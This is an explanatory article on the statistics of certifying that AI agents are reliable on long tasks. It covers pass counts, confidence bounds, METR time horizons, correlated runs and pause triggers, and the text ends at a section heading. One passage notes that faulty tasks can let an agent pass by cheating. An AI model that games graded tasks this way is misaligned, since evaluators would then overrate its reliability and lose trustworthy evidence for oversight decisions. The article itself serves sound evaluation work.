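# How many trials it takes to certify that an AI agent is reliable on long tasks

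## What a claim of 80, 95 or 99 percent reliability means

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task step by step using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. Its *reliability* is the probability that it completes, without human help, a task drawn from a stated population of tasks. For short tasks, an evaluator can estimate that probability by running the agent hundreds of times and counting its successes. For tasks that take a person days or weeks, each trial is expensive and suitable tasks are scarce, so any estimate is based on few trials.

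Much may depend on the reliability figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) noted that many leading developers had committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the prospect of slowing AI development had reached the front pages in the United States.

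Suppose a policy requires a developer to pause once its agents can do week-long AI research tasks unaided 95 percent of the time, or 99 percent in a more permissive version. Both versions contain a *pause trigger*, a measured condition under which a policy requires AI development to stop or slow. Someone then has to establish whether the agents meet that condition.

### Three numbers in one claim

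The policy specifies a success rate and a task length. Testing it requires a third number, the confidence level, and people often confuse the three.

An agent with 95 percent reliability will, on average, complete 95 of every 100 tasks from the population.

*Task length* is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, however long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents. A "week-long" task may therefore take an agent much less than a week.

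The *confidence level* is how often the testing procedure would avoid a false certificate if the evaluator repeated it. Suppose an evaluator certifies 95 percent reliability for any agent that completes ten tasks in a row. An agent whose true reliability is only 90 percent will do this about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and the evaluator will wrongly certify it each time. At a 95 percent confidence level, an agent below the mark gets a certificate at most 5 percent of the time. Unless stated otherwise, the confidence level is 95 percent and one-sided, which means that the whole 5 percent allowance is for false certificates.

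In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR cited a sentence about Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to correct misreadings of his group's work. The model had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 50 percent is the reliability, so METR's estimate was that the model failed half the time on tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95 percent is the confidence level for the estimate of that task length, and the interval is two-sided, with 2.5 percent at each end. A hurried reader might mistake the 95 percent for the model's reliability.

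The interval is also wide, with an upper end about eleven times its lower end. Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate for the next version of the model was no more precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and said she did not take the specific number literally.

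### The population of tasks

An agent's reliability is relative to a distribution of tasks, so the same agent can have a different success rate if the distribution changes. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit in their statistical treatment, which starts by assuming such a distribution and defines the success rate relative to it.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The figures can be very different for other kinds of tasks. Kwa reports that when METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the lengths that agents could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter.

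Reliability also varies within software work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as limited resources or a novel situation. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The average task scored 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task in the suite.

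A pause trigger for "AI research tasks" would cover at least two kinds of work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested both. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with a checkable answer that take a person about a week. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the best model on that task was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. An agent could therefore meet a 95 percent trigger on tasks with checkable answers and fall far short of it on work like evaluation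 design.

There is another large gap between how agents perform on test suites and how they perform on the work that companies give them internally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to find the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. According to Faisal, Naam's results were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. For comparable models, Naam's estimates from METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

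Part of that gap may come from how task length is measured rather than from the agents. On a handful of real programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR measures task length by how long outsiders take. If the companies' figures are instead based on staff who already know the project, they would count the same work as a much shorter task. A policy on "week-long" tasks therefore has to specify whether the week is measured for outsiders or for people who know the project.

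### Two readings of a success rate

Suppose that the evaluator has fixed the population. "Succeeds 50 percent of the time" can still mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has an even chance on every task. METR's data show a mixture. It put the 50 percent mark for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent:

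- succeeded on every attempt for about a third of the tasks
- failed on every attempt for about a third
- sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the remaining third.

If the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks in the last group, its overall success rate is 50 percent, but that figure doesn't show what mix of results produced it.

The same ambiguity applies at 95 percent, and it affects what a developer can do with the agent. If an agent always solves 95 tasks in 100 and never solves the other five, running it again on a failed task is useless. But a developer that learned to recognise those five could keep them for its own staff and give the agent the rest, which it would always solve. If the agent instead has a 95 percent chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt, nobody can sort the tasks in advance, but a second attempt helps. Both attempts fail on only one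 task in 400 (0.05 times 0.05), so the success rate rises to 99.75 percent, provided that someone can tell when the first attempt has failed. That may be easy for a program with a test suite, but for a week of open-ended research it may take an expert days.

The definition of reliability covers both cases because it concerns one attempt at one task from the population. This makes it a workable basis for testing, but it also means that two agents with the same reliability can differ quite a bit in how useful they are to a laboratory that wants to automate its research. A policymaker would want to know this before settling on a single number.

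### The time horizon

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so a success rate means little without a task length. Kwa and colleagues proposed choosing a success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, and reporting the task length at which an agent is predicted to achieve it. This length is the agent's *time horizon* at that success rate.

They assembled 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, in more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts success from task length. For o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, the curve predicted 50 percent success on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes. This task length, called the 50 percent horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months across models released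 since 2019. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

In the 2025 data, horizons at an 80 percent success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one 40-hour week would have an 80 percent horizon of about seven to ten hours. Faisal says that models can finish a week's work but gives no success rate. METR's headline figures have been for 50 percent, and a statement like this is not evidence about reliability at 95 percent.

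METR addresses two other common misreadings on its page. A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can run without supervision. An evaluator also cannot make a long task by adding up short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such tasks are much harder to produce in quantity.

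The human times also contain errors. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite had no valid measurement, so an expert supplied the value. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated the effect of a systematic error. If the recorded times were all off by about as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasters but less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a particular agent has crossed a one-week threshold.

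### Why unsupervised work needs more than 50 percent

A success rate of 50 percent can be very useful if a person checks the results and keeps only the good ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Gary Marcus's newsletter site, one contributor contrasts this with a product whose output goes directly to customers, which he or she says must be 95 to 99.9 percent reliable, depending on the field. That range is a practitioner's rule of thumb, as is Kwa's figure of 98 percent or more for tasks to be worth automating when failure is costly and the result is hard to verify.

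The reliability thresholds are high because the chance of completing a whole series of tasks falls with each task added. The last column of the table assumes that each task builds on the one before it, and that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next.

| Reliability | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance that ten tasks in a row all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 | 0.1 percent |
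| 80 percent | 200 | 11 percent |
| 95 percent | 50 | 60 percent |
| 98 percent | 20 | 82 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 | 90 percent |

Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent removes four failures out of five. An unsupervised research project of ten tasks goes wrong about four times in ten at 95 percent reliability, and about one time in ten at 99 percent. Human labour does not fall by as much as the number of failures, though. Kwa expects an agent that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to fix.

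The evidence is also weakest at these high success rates. Kwa and colleagues said that their dataset was too limited to measure horizons at rates such as 95 percent with any confidence. METR reports no horizons at 99 percent, explaining that accurate measurement would take many more tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Certifying and ruling out

To *certify* a reliability value is to show, at a stated confidence level, that the agent's reliability is at least that value. To *rule out* a value is to show, at a stated confidence level, that the agent's reliability is below it.

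A test may neither certify a level of reliability nor rule it out. Ten successes in ten week-long tasks would not rule out 95 percent reliability, but they would not certify it either, since an agent that is 90 percent reliable would get the same result about a third of the time. An agent without a certificate may be unreliable, or it may be excellent but not tested enough. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length. METR based its published horizons up to May 2026 on a suite of 228 tasks across all lengths.

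## Counting passes and failures

The simplest way to test a reliability claim is to give the agent tasks from the population, grade each result as a pass or a failure, and count both. The evaluator does not need to know why the agent fails. The mathematics is well established because surgeons and manufacturers have long had to decide what a record with no failures implies about the true failure rate.

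### A run with no failures

Let p be the agent's true reliability, the probability that it passes any one trial. If the trials are independent, the agent passes two in a row with probability p × p, and n in a row with probability p^n.

Suppose the evaluator wants to certify 95 percent. An agent with exactly that reliability has a 0.95^n chance of n straight passes, and any worse agent has a smaller chance. If n is large enough to bring 0.95^n down to 0.05, an agent below the mark will get a certificate less than 5 percent of the time. To find that n, set the probability equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

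p^n = 0.05

n × ln p = ln 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln p

For 95 percent reliability, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the test needs 59 straight passes. The same calculation gives 13.4 for 80 percent and 298.1 for 99 percent, which round up to 14 and 299.

Solving the same formula for reliability gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) after n straight passes. Ten successes in ten tasks therefore certify a reliability of at least 74 percent.

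At a 90 percent confidence level, 0.10 replaces 0.05, and certifying 99 percent reliability takes 230 straight passes. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives almost the same number, 229.1, for how many cases a researcher must observe to have a 90 percent chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100. Passing every trial is evidence that an agent is good when the test is long enough that a bad agent would probably have failed at least once.

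Evaluators should check whether a published 95 percent confidence figure is one-sided or two-sided. Bland's table of confidence limits is two-sided, with 2.5 percent at each end, and gives about 350 cases without the event as enough to show that its rate is below 1 percent. The table is rounded, and the exact number is 368. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents still work after a change, also halves the error allowance in its formula for the lower bound. At a nominal 95 percent confidence, it therefore requires 72 straight passes to certify 95 percent reliability, compared with 59 for a one-sided test.

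### Allowing for a failure or two

One unlucky run is enough to fail a test that permits no failures. The evaluator can instead decide in advance to tolerate one or two, in exchange for more trials. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

p^n + n × (1 − p) × p^(n−1)

With p at 0.95 and n at 93, the chance of no failures is about 0.8 percent and the chance of exactly one is about 4.1 percent, for a total of just under 5 percent. With 92 trials, the total is slightly over 5 percent. The table gives the smallest number of trials for each combination.

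| Reliability to certify | Confidence level | No failures | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 95 percent | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 95 percent | 90 percent | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 230 | 388 | 531 |

Certifying 99 percent reliability takes about five times as many trials as certifying 95 percent, because the permitted failure rate is five times smaller. In a test that allows no failures, lowering the confidence level from 95 to 90 percent reduces the number of trials by nearly a quarter, but it doubles the permitted risk of certifying an agent that falls short of the required reliability.

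These numbers hold only if the evaluator sets the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before starting. Tests that can stop early need different calculations.

### The rule of three

A well-known shortcut comes from the same formula. The lower bound after n straight passes is 0.05^(1/n), which equals exp(−2.996/n). Round 2.996 up to 3, and use the fact that exp(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. The bound becomes:

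1 − 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Medicine adopted this rule for judging the risk of complications that have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications.

The rule of three is least accurate for small samples. After ten straight passes, it gives a lower bound of 70 percent, when the exact figure is 74 percent. After three, it gives zero, when the exact figure is 37 percent. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples above 30, while Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, suggests 100 or more. Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023), in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, use exp(−3/n)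 instead, which they found to be the better bound for samples smaller than 1,054. After ten passes, this formula gives 74.1 percent, which matches the exact value to one decimal place.

The error hardly matters for planning a test. The rule gives 15, 60 and 300 trials for the three thresholds, one more than necessary in each case, and it never gives too few.

A similar shortcut works when the test allows failures. The number of trials needed is about 4.74 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate if the test allows one failure, or 6.30 divided by that rate if it allows two. For 99 percent reliability, this gives 474 and 630 trials, both within two of the exact values in the table.

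### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that covers any number of failures. Suppose an agent has passed x of n trials. For each candidate value of the agent's reliability, the evaluator calculates the chance that an agent with that reliability would pass x or more, and rejects the value as too low if the chance is 5 percent or less. The lower bound is the value at which the chance is exactly 5 percent.

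Scholz derives the bound step by step and shows that it is a point on a standard curve, the beta distribution. Anyone with a spreadsheet can compute it with BETAINV(0.05, x, n − x + 1). After 100 trials the results are:

- no failures: 97.0 percent
- one failure: 95.3 percent
- two failures: 93.8 percent
- three failures: 92.4 percent.

Passing 97 of 100 tasks therefore does not show that an agent is 95 percent reliable. Scholz checks his formula on a larger case, 12 events in 1,600 trials, and gets an upper bound of 1.21 percent on the event rate. If those events were an agent's failures, its observed success rate would be 99.25 percent, but its lower bound would be 98.79 percent, so it could not be certified as 99 percent reliable.

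The sample-size table in this section gives the fewest trials at which the same bound reaches the threshold. With no failures in n trials, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

The method is attractive for certification because it guarantees that, whatever the agent's true reliability, the bound exceeds it at most 5 percent of the time. The drawback is that the actual error rate is often well below 5 percent. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call the two-sided version "wastefully conservative" and say it is not a good choice unless the user insists on strict adherence to the stated level. Scholz still prefers the method for rare events such as accidents, and considers the extra caution a benefit.

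An evaluator can avoid most of the waste by choosing the number of trials carefully. An agent just below 95 percent reliability passes the 59-trial test 4.8 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent allowed. With 92 trials the evaluator still cannot permit a failure, and that agent's chance of passing drops to 0.9 percent. The extra trials also lower a 99 percent reliable agent's chance of passing, from 55 percent to 40 percent. With 93 trials the test can permit one failure, and the 99 percent reliable agent's chance rises to 76 percent.

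### Other intervals

Most introductory textbooks teach the normal approximation, or Wald interval. Its lower bound is the observed success rate minus a multiple of the estimated standard error, which is the square root of (observed success rate × observed failure rate / n), where n is the number of trials. When there are no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and even a single successful trial would certify 100 percent reliability.

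McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, show the effect by comparing four methods. For an event that has not happened in 100 trials, the 95 percent Wald interval runs from zero to zero, while the Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 3.62 percent and the Wilson interval to 3.70 percent. McGrath and Burke also calculated how often each interval would contain a true event rate of 1 percent, the failure rate of a 99 percent reliable agent. The Wald interval contains it only 18 percent of the time with 20 trials and 63 percent of the time with 100 trials.

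Larger samples do not reliably fix this. Brown and colleagues calculated how often the nominal 95 percent Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5 percent. This coverage climbs to 94.5 percent at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2 percent at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which occur about 15 percent of the time. The upper end of their interval is just above 0.5 percent at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so at 592 their intervals all miss the true rate. A 99.5 percent reliable agent fails at this same rate, so an evaluator who runs 600 trials on it and uses the Wald interval also gets coverage well below 95 percent.

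Wilson's method avoids the collapse by computing the standard error from the candidate reliability rather than the observed rate. After n straight passes, its one-sided lower bound is n / (n + 2.71). The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution over possible reliabilities and updates it with the results. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that the Jeffreys formula is very close to Clopper and Pearson's. Its lower bound is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, where Clopper and Pearson use x and n − x + 1.

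Brown and colleagues recommend either of these two intervals for samples of up to 40. They judge an interval mainly by whether its coverage stays close to 95 percent for most true values, and accept that it will sometimes fall short. That is sensible for a researcher estimating many different proportions, but a regulator has a single threshold near 100 percent and needs a one-sided guarantee there.

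The next table compares the methods on that basis, along with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can differ from its true value. The first three columns of numbers show how many straight passes each method needs to certify success rates of 80, 95 and 99 percent. The last column shows how often an agent with a true success rate just below 95 percent would pass the test for 95 percent.

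| Method | 80 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent | False certificates at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 14 | 59 | 299 | 4.8 percent |
| Wilson | 11 | 52 | 268 | 6.9 percent |
| Jeffreys | 9 | 38 | 191 | 14 percent |
| Normal approximation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95 percent |
| Hoeffding | 38 | 600 | 14,979 | nearly 0 |

The shorter tests need fewer trials because they exceed the 5 percent limit. Brown and colleagues knew that the Jeffreys interval's coverage drops sharply near 0 and 100 percent, and proposed replacing its bound for a perfect record with the exact one. With that change, the evaluator is back to the Clopper-Pearson figure.

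The error in Wilson's method depends on the confidence level. *AgentAssay* uses Clopper-Pearson in its proofs and Wilson in practice, arguing that their coverage is similar. This holds for its two-sided 95 percent interval and a perfect record, where certifying 95 percent reliability takes 73 passes by Wilson and 72 by Clopper-Pearson. In a one-sided test at 95 percent, Wilson requires 52 passes and Clopper-Pearson requires 59. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) adds that researchers usually plot coverage for both tails together, which makes Wilson's method look better than it does when each tail is plotted separately.

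Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any outcome with a fixed range, but its bounds are looser than necessary when almost every trial succeeds, because they don't account for how little the results vary. Clopper-Pearson is the right default for certifying high reliability from passes and failures.

### The chance that a good agent passes

The calculations so far limit the risk of certifying a bad agent. Test plans often leave out the opposite risk of failing to certify a good one.

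An agent that is truly 99.5 percent reliable fails half as often as a 99 percent threshold permits. If the test for 99 percent requires 299 straight passes, the agent's chance of passing is 0.995^299, or 22 percent, so it would fail to earn a certificate nearly four times in five. If the certificate triggers a pause, the pause would usually not happen even though the agent had met the condition.

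The result is much the same at the other thresholds. An agent exactly at the threshold passes a test that permits no failures about 5 percent of the time. An agent with half that failure rate passes about 22 percent of the time, because halving the failure rate changes the probability of passing to roughly its square root.

An agent would need to be 99.93 percent reliable to have an 80 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test, 99.6 percent for the 59-trial test, and 98.4 percent for the 14-trial test. Because these tests permit no failures, they are likely to certify only agents that are much more reliable than the threshold requires. In each case, an agent with an 80 percent chance of passing fails only about one-thirteenth as often as the threshold permits.

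A fairer test permits more failures and runs longer. The evaluator chooses the smallest number of trials at which an agent below the threshold passes less than 5 percent of the time and the good agent passes at least 80 percent of the time. For a good agent that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, that number is 1,941, with up to 12 failures allowed. Over that many trials, an agent at exactly 99 percent would average 19.4 failures and the good agent 9.7, so a limit of 12 separates them reasonably well. The good agent passes this test 82 percent of the time, but would pass the next smaller design, 1,818 trials with up to 11 failures, only 79.5 percent of the time.

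| Reliability to certify | True reliability | Chance of passing with no failures permitted | Trials for an 80 percent chance | Failures permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 23 percent | 82 | 10 |
| 95 percent | 97.5 percent | 22 percent | 361 | 11 |
| 95 percent | 98 percent | 30 percent | 234 | 6 |
| 95 percent | 99 percent | 55 percent | 124 | 2 |
| 99 percent | 99.5 percent | 22 percent | 1,941 | 12 |
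| 99 percent | 99.9 percent | 74 percent | 473 | 1 |

The number of trials depends heavily on how far the agent's success rate is above the threshold. To certify 99 percent reliability, an agent that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time needs about a quarter as many trials as one that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. An agent at 99.2 percent also meets the threshold, but it needs roughly 14,000 trials according to the usual normal-approximation formula for sample sizes. No practical test on long tasks will distinguish it from an agent at 98.9 percent.

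Comparing an agent's options also takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines how agents recover from failures and tests a Hoeffding-based certificate for the best recovery action. In simulations where the best action led by 40 percentage points, the certificate identified it 40.5 percent of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9 percent of the time with 128. When the lead was 6 points, it succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time, even with 512 runs, though there were no false certificates. Real differences in such experiments are typically 5 to 10 points, so certifying a winner would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

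An evaluator planning a test should state three numbers: the reliability threshold, the risk of certifying an agent that falls below it, and how reliable an agent must be to have a decent chance of passing. Without the third number, a failed test is hard to interpret. Failing does not show that the agent is below the threshold, because showing that takes a separate calculation.

### A recent application

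*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a related problem. A company buys a control program, or *policy*, from a vendor that will not reveal how it works, so the company can only run it and watch. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not reach its goal or if it exceeds a safety budget, so a policy cannot look safe by giving up early.

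The threshold is a failure rate of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. An appendix lists how many episodes the company needs for each number of observed failures. The last column gives the corresponding observed failure rate.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3 percent |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9 percent |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7 percent |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3 percent |
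| 20 | 538 | 3.7 percent |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2 percent |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4 percent |

The first three rows match the 90 percent confidence figures given earlier for 95 percent reliability. The later rows show that more episodes are needed as a policy's true failure rate gets closer to the threshold. A policy that truly fails 3.3 percent of the time has slightly better than an even chance of passing at 306 episodes. One that fails 4.4 percent of the time needs well over 2,000 episodes for similar odds.

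GS and colleagues tested 12 policies in three simulated environments, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. Only two policies passed under noise-free conditions. One rejected policy, which steered a simulated car, failed in 4.6 percent of episodes, below the 5 percent limit, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 percent. The bound was that high partly because the researchers divided their 10 percent error allowance among nine noise settings, so that their conclusions would hold for all nine at once. At 90 percent confidence for this one test, the upper bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed. An evaluator who certifies an agent on several task lengths, or tests several agents together, must also choose between running more trials and accepting a higher risk that at least one certificate is false.

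The appendix also suggests saving effort by starting small and adding episodes only while a certificate still looks feasible, but this can make the test easier to pass. Suppose the evaluator runs 45 episodes, passes the policy if there are no failures, and continues to 77 if there is exactly one, passing the policy if there are no more. A policy right at the 5 percent limit would then pass 14.5 percent of the time instead of 10, because it gets a second chance. The table's figures apply only if the evaluator chose the number of episodes beforehand.

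### What the calculation assumes

Every number in this section depends on four assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, states its assumptions next to its results and presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as conditional on them. Anyone who issues a reliability certificate should do the same.

First, the trials must be independent, meaning that one result does not change the odds of another. GS and colleagues can ensure this because their simulator starts each episode from a fresh random state. Agent evaluations often violate this requirement by running the same task many times. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of five attempts at one booking task, which tend to succeed or fail together.

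The second assumption is that the agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and budget, stays the same throughout the trials. If the developer changes any of these after 150 trials, the evaluator no longer has 299 trials of one agent. For the same reason, a certificate for one version does not carry over to the next.

Third, the evaluator must draw the tasks at random from the population named in the claim. If the 59 tasks are the ones that were easiest to write and score, the certificate covers only tasks of that kind. If every trial uses a freshly drawn task, an agent that always fails the same 5 percent of tasks has the same chance of a perfect record, 0.95^59, as an agent that has a 5 percent chance of failing each task.

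Finally, the grading must be correct. Passing work that should have failed makes an agent look more reliable than it is, and failing good work can keep a reliable agent from being certified.

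## When long tasks are few, alike or wrongly graded

Suites of long tasks do not come close to meeting the assumptions behind a count of passes and failures. They contain few tasks, many of them similar, and some tasks have faults that block a correct solution or let an agent pass by cheating.

### What METR's suite contains

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short, and the other 162 come from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of research and software engineering tasks. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and that an agent typically attempts each task eight times.

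According to METR's announcement of the suite, only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. The suite therefore provides no trials for a policy about 40-hour tasks. For a policy about tasks of eight hours or more, success on all 31 would give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/31), or about 91 percent.

| Tasks | Number | Lower bound after a perfect score |
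|---|---|---|
| Eight hours or more, with a measured human time | 5 | 55 percent |
| Eight hours or more, in the previous version of the suite | 14 | 81 percent |
| Eight hours or more | 31 | 91 percent |
| Whole suite | 228 | 98.7 percent |

The 31 long tasks are enough to certify 80 percent reliability, even if the agent fails two of them. If it passes all 31, they certify 91 percent, and a single failure lowers that to 86 percent. They are too few to certify 95 percent, which takes 59 straight passes.

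Some of the 31 may not be eight-hour tasks. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It later found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It also warned that it had probably overestimated the length of most of the longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

METR also did not draw the tasks at random from a defined population. It says it updated its pool without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. With the revised suite, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and random noise.

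### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

An evaluator with 31 long tasks might run the agent six times on each and count the runs as 186 trials. If the agent passed every time, the usual formula would give a lower bound of 98.4 percent on its success rate.

This is a mistake. An agent might solve just under 95 percent of the tasks in the population on every attempt and never solve the others. If it solved all 31 tasks in the suite once, it would also pass the other five attempts at each. The evaluator would therefore have about a 20 percent chance of wrongly certifying 95 percent reliability, which is four times the permitted risk.

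Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the mathematics. Suppose there are M tasks with m runs each. Let v be the variance in the agent's success probability from task to task, and let q be the average variance between runs of the same task. The average success rate then has a variance of:

v / M + q / (M × m)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The first shrinks only when the evaluator adds tasks.

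The *effective sample size* follows from this. A single run has a total variance of v + q, and the correlation between two runs of the same task is r = v / (v + q). An average of n independent trials would have a variance of (v + q) / n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives:

n = (M × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The numerator is the total number of runs. For 31 tasks with six runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 186 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 53. The table shows other values and the limit as the number of runs per task grows indefinitely.

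| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size, six runs per task | Limit with unlimited runs | Approximate lower bound after 186 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | none | 98.4 percent |
| 0.2 | 93 | 155 | 96.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 53 | 62 | 94.5 percent |
| 0.67 | 43 | 47 | 93.3 percent |
| 0.8 | 37 | 39 | 92.3 percent |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 90.8 percent |

The bounds in the last column are approximate because the formula gives the variance of an average, while a certificate depends on the chance of a perfect record. An evaluator who does not know the correlation can rely only on the bottom row. If the agent's chance of solving a task is p, its chance of passing all six attempts is p^6, which is at most p. Six runs per task therefore give the same guaranteed bound as one.

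On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each mixed task, the correlation between repeated trials of the same task would be two thirds. At that level, 31 tasks cannot provide the 59 effective trials needed to certify 95 percent reliability, however often the evaluator repeats them. The correlation may be different for an agent that passes almost everything.

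Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. They grouped each model's runs by task, and in 83 percent of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task length, the figure would be about 60 percent. Even that is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. One of their statistical models allows for this correlation between runs and gives each run less weight when a model has attempted a task many times.

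Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also found systematic departures from independence. They cite earlier results from tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers. GPT-4o passed 61 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks, and it passed all eight of eight attempts 25 percent of the time. If runs were independent and tasks equally difficult, that rate would have been only 2 percent.

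Their benchmark has 99 tasks in each of four length bands, and each agent attempts every task three times. This gives 297 runs per band, two short of the 299 needed to certify 99 percent reliability. But those runs cover only 99 different tasks, and a perfect record on 99 tasks gives a lower bound on reliability of only 97 percent. The longest band also starts at two hours, so most of its tasks could be far shorter than a week.

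Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks to show how much ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task understates the error. They drew each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1, and the average success rate was 48 percent. Treating the 400 runs as separate trials gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3 points, about the same as for 47 independent trials.

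They then applied the method to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, to compare a model before and after further training. Each of the five business scenarios had about 100 tasks. The success rates had standard errors of 3.0 to 4.2 points, but the difference between the two versions had a standard error of only 0.8 to 1.2 points, because both versions attempted the same tasks and much of the variation in difficulty cancelled out. It is therefore easier to show that one agent is better than another than that either has reached a fixed threshold.

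### Tasks that resemble each other

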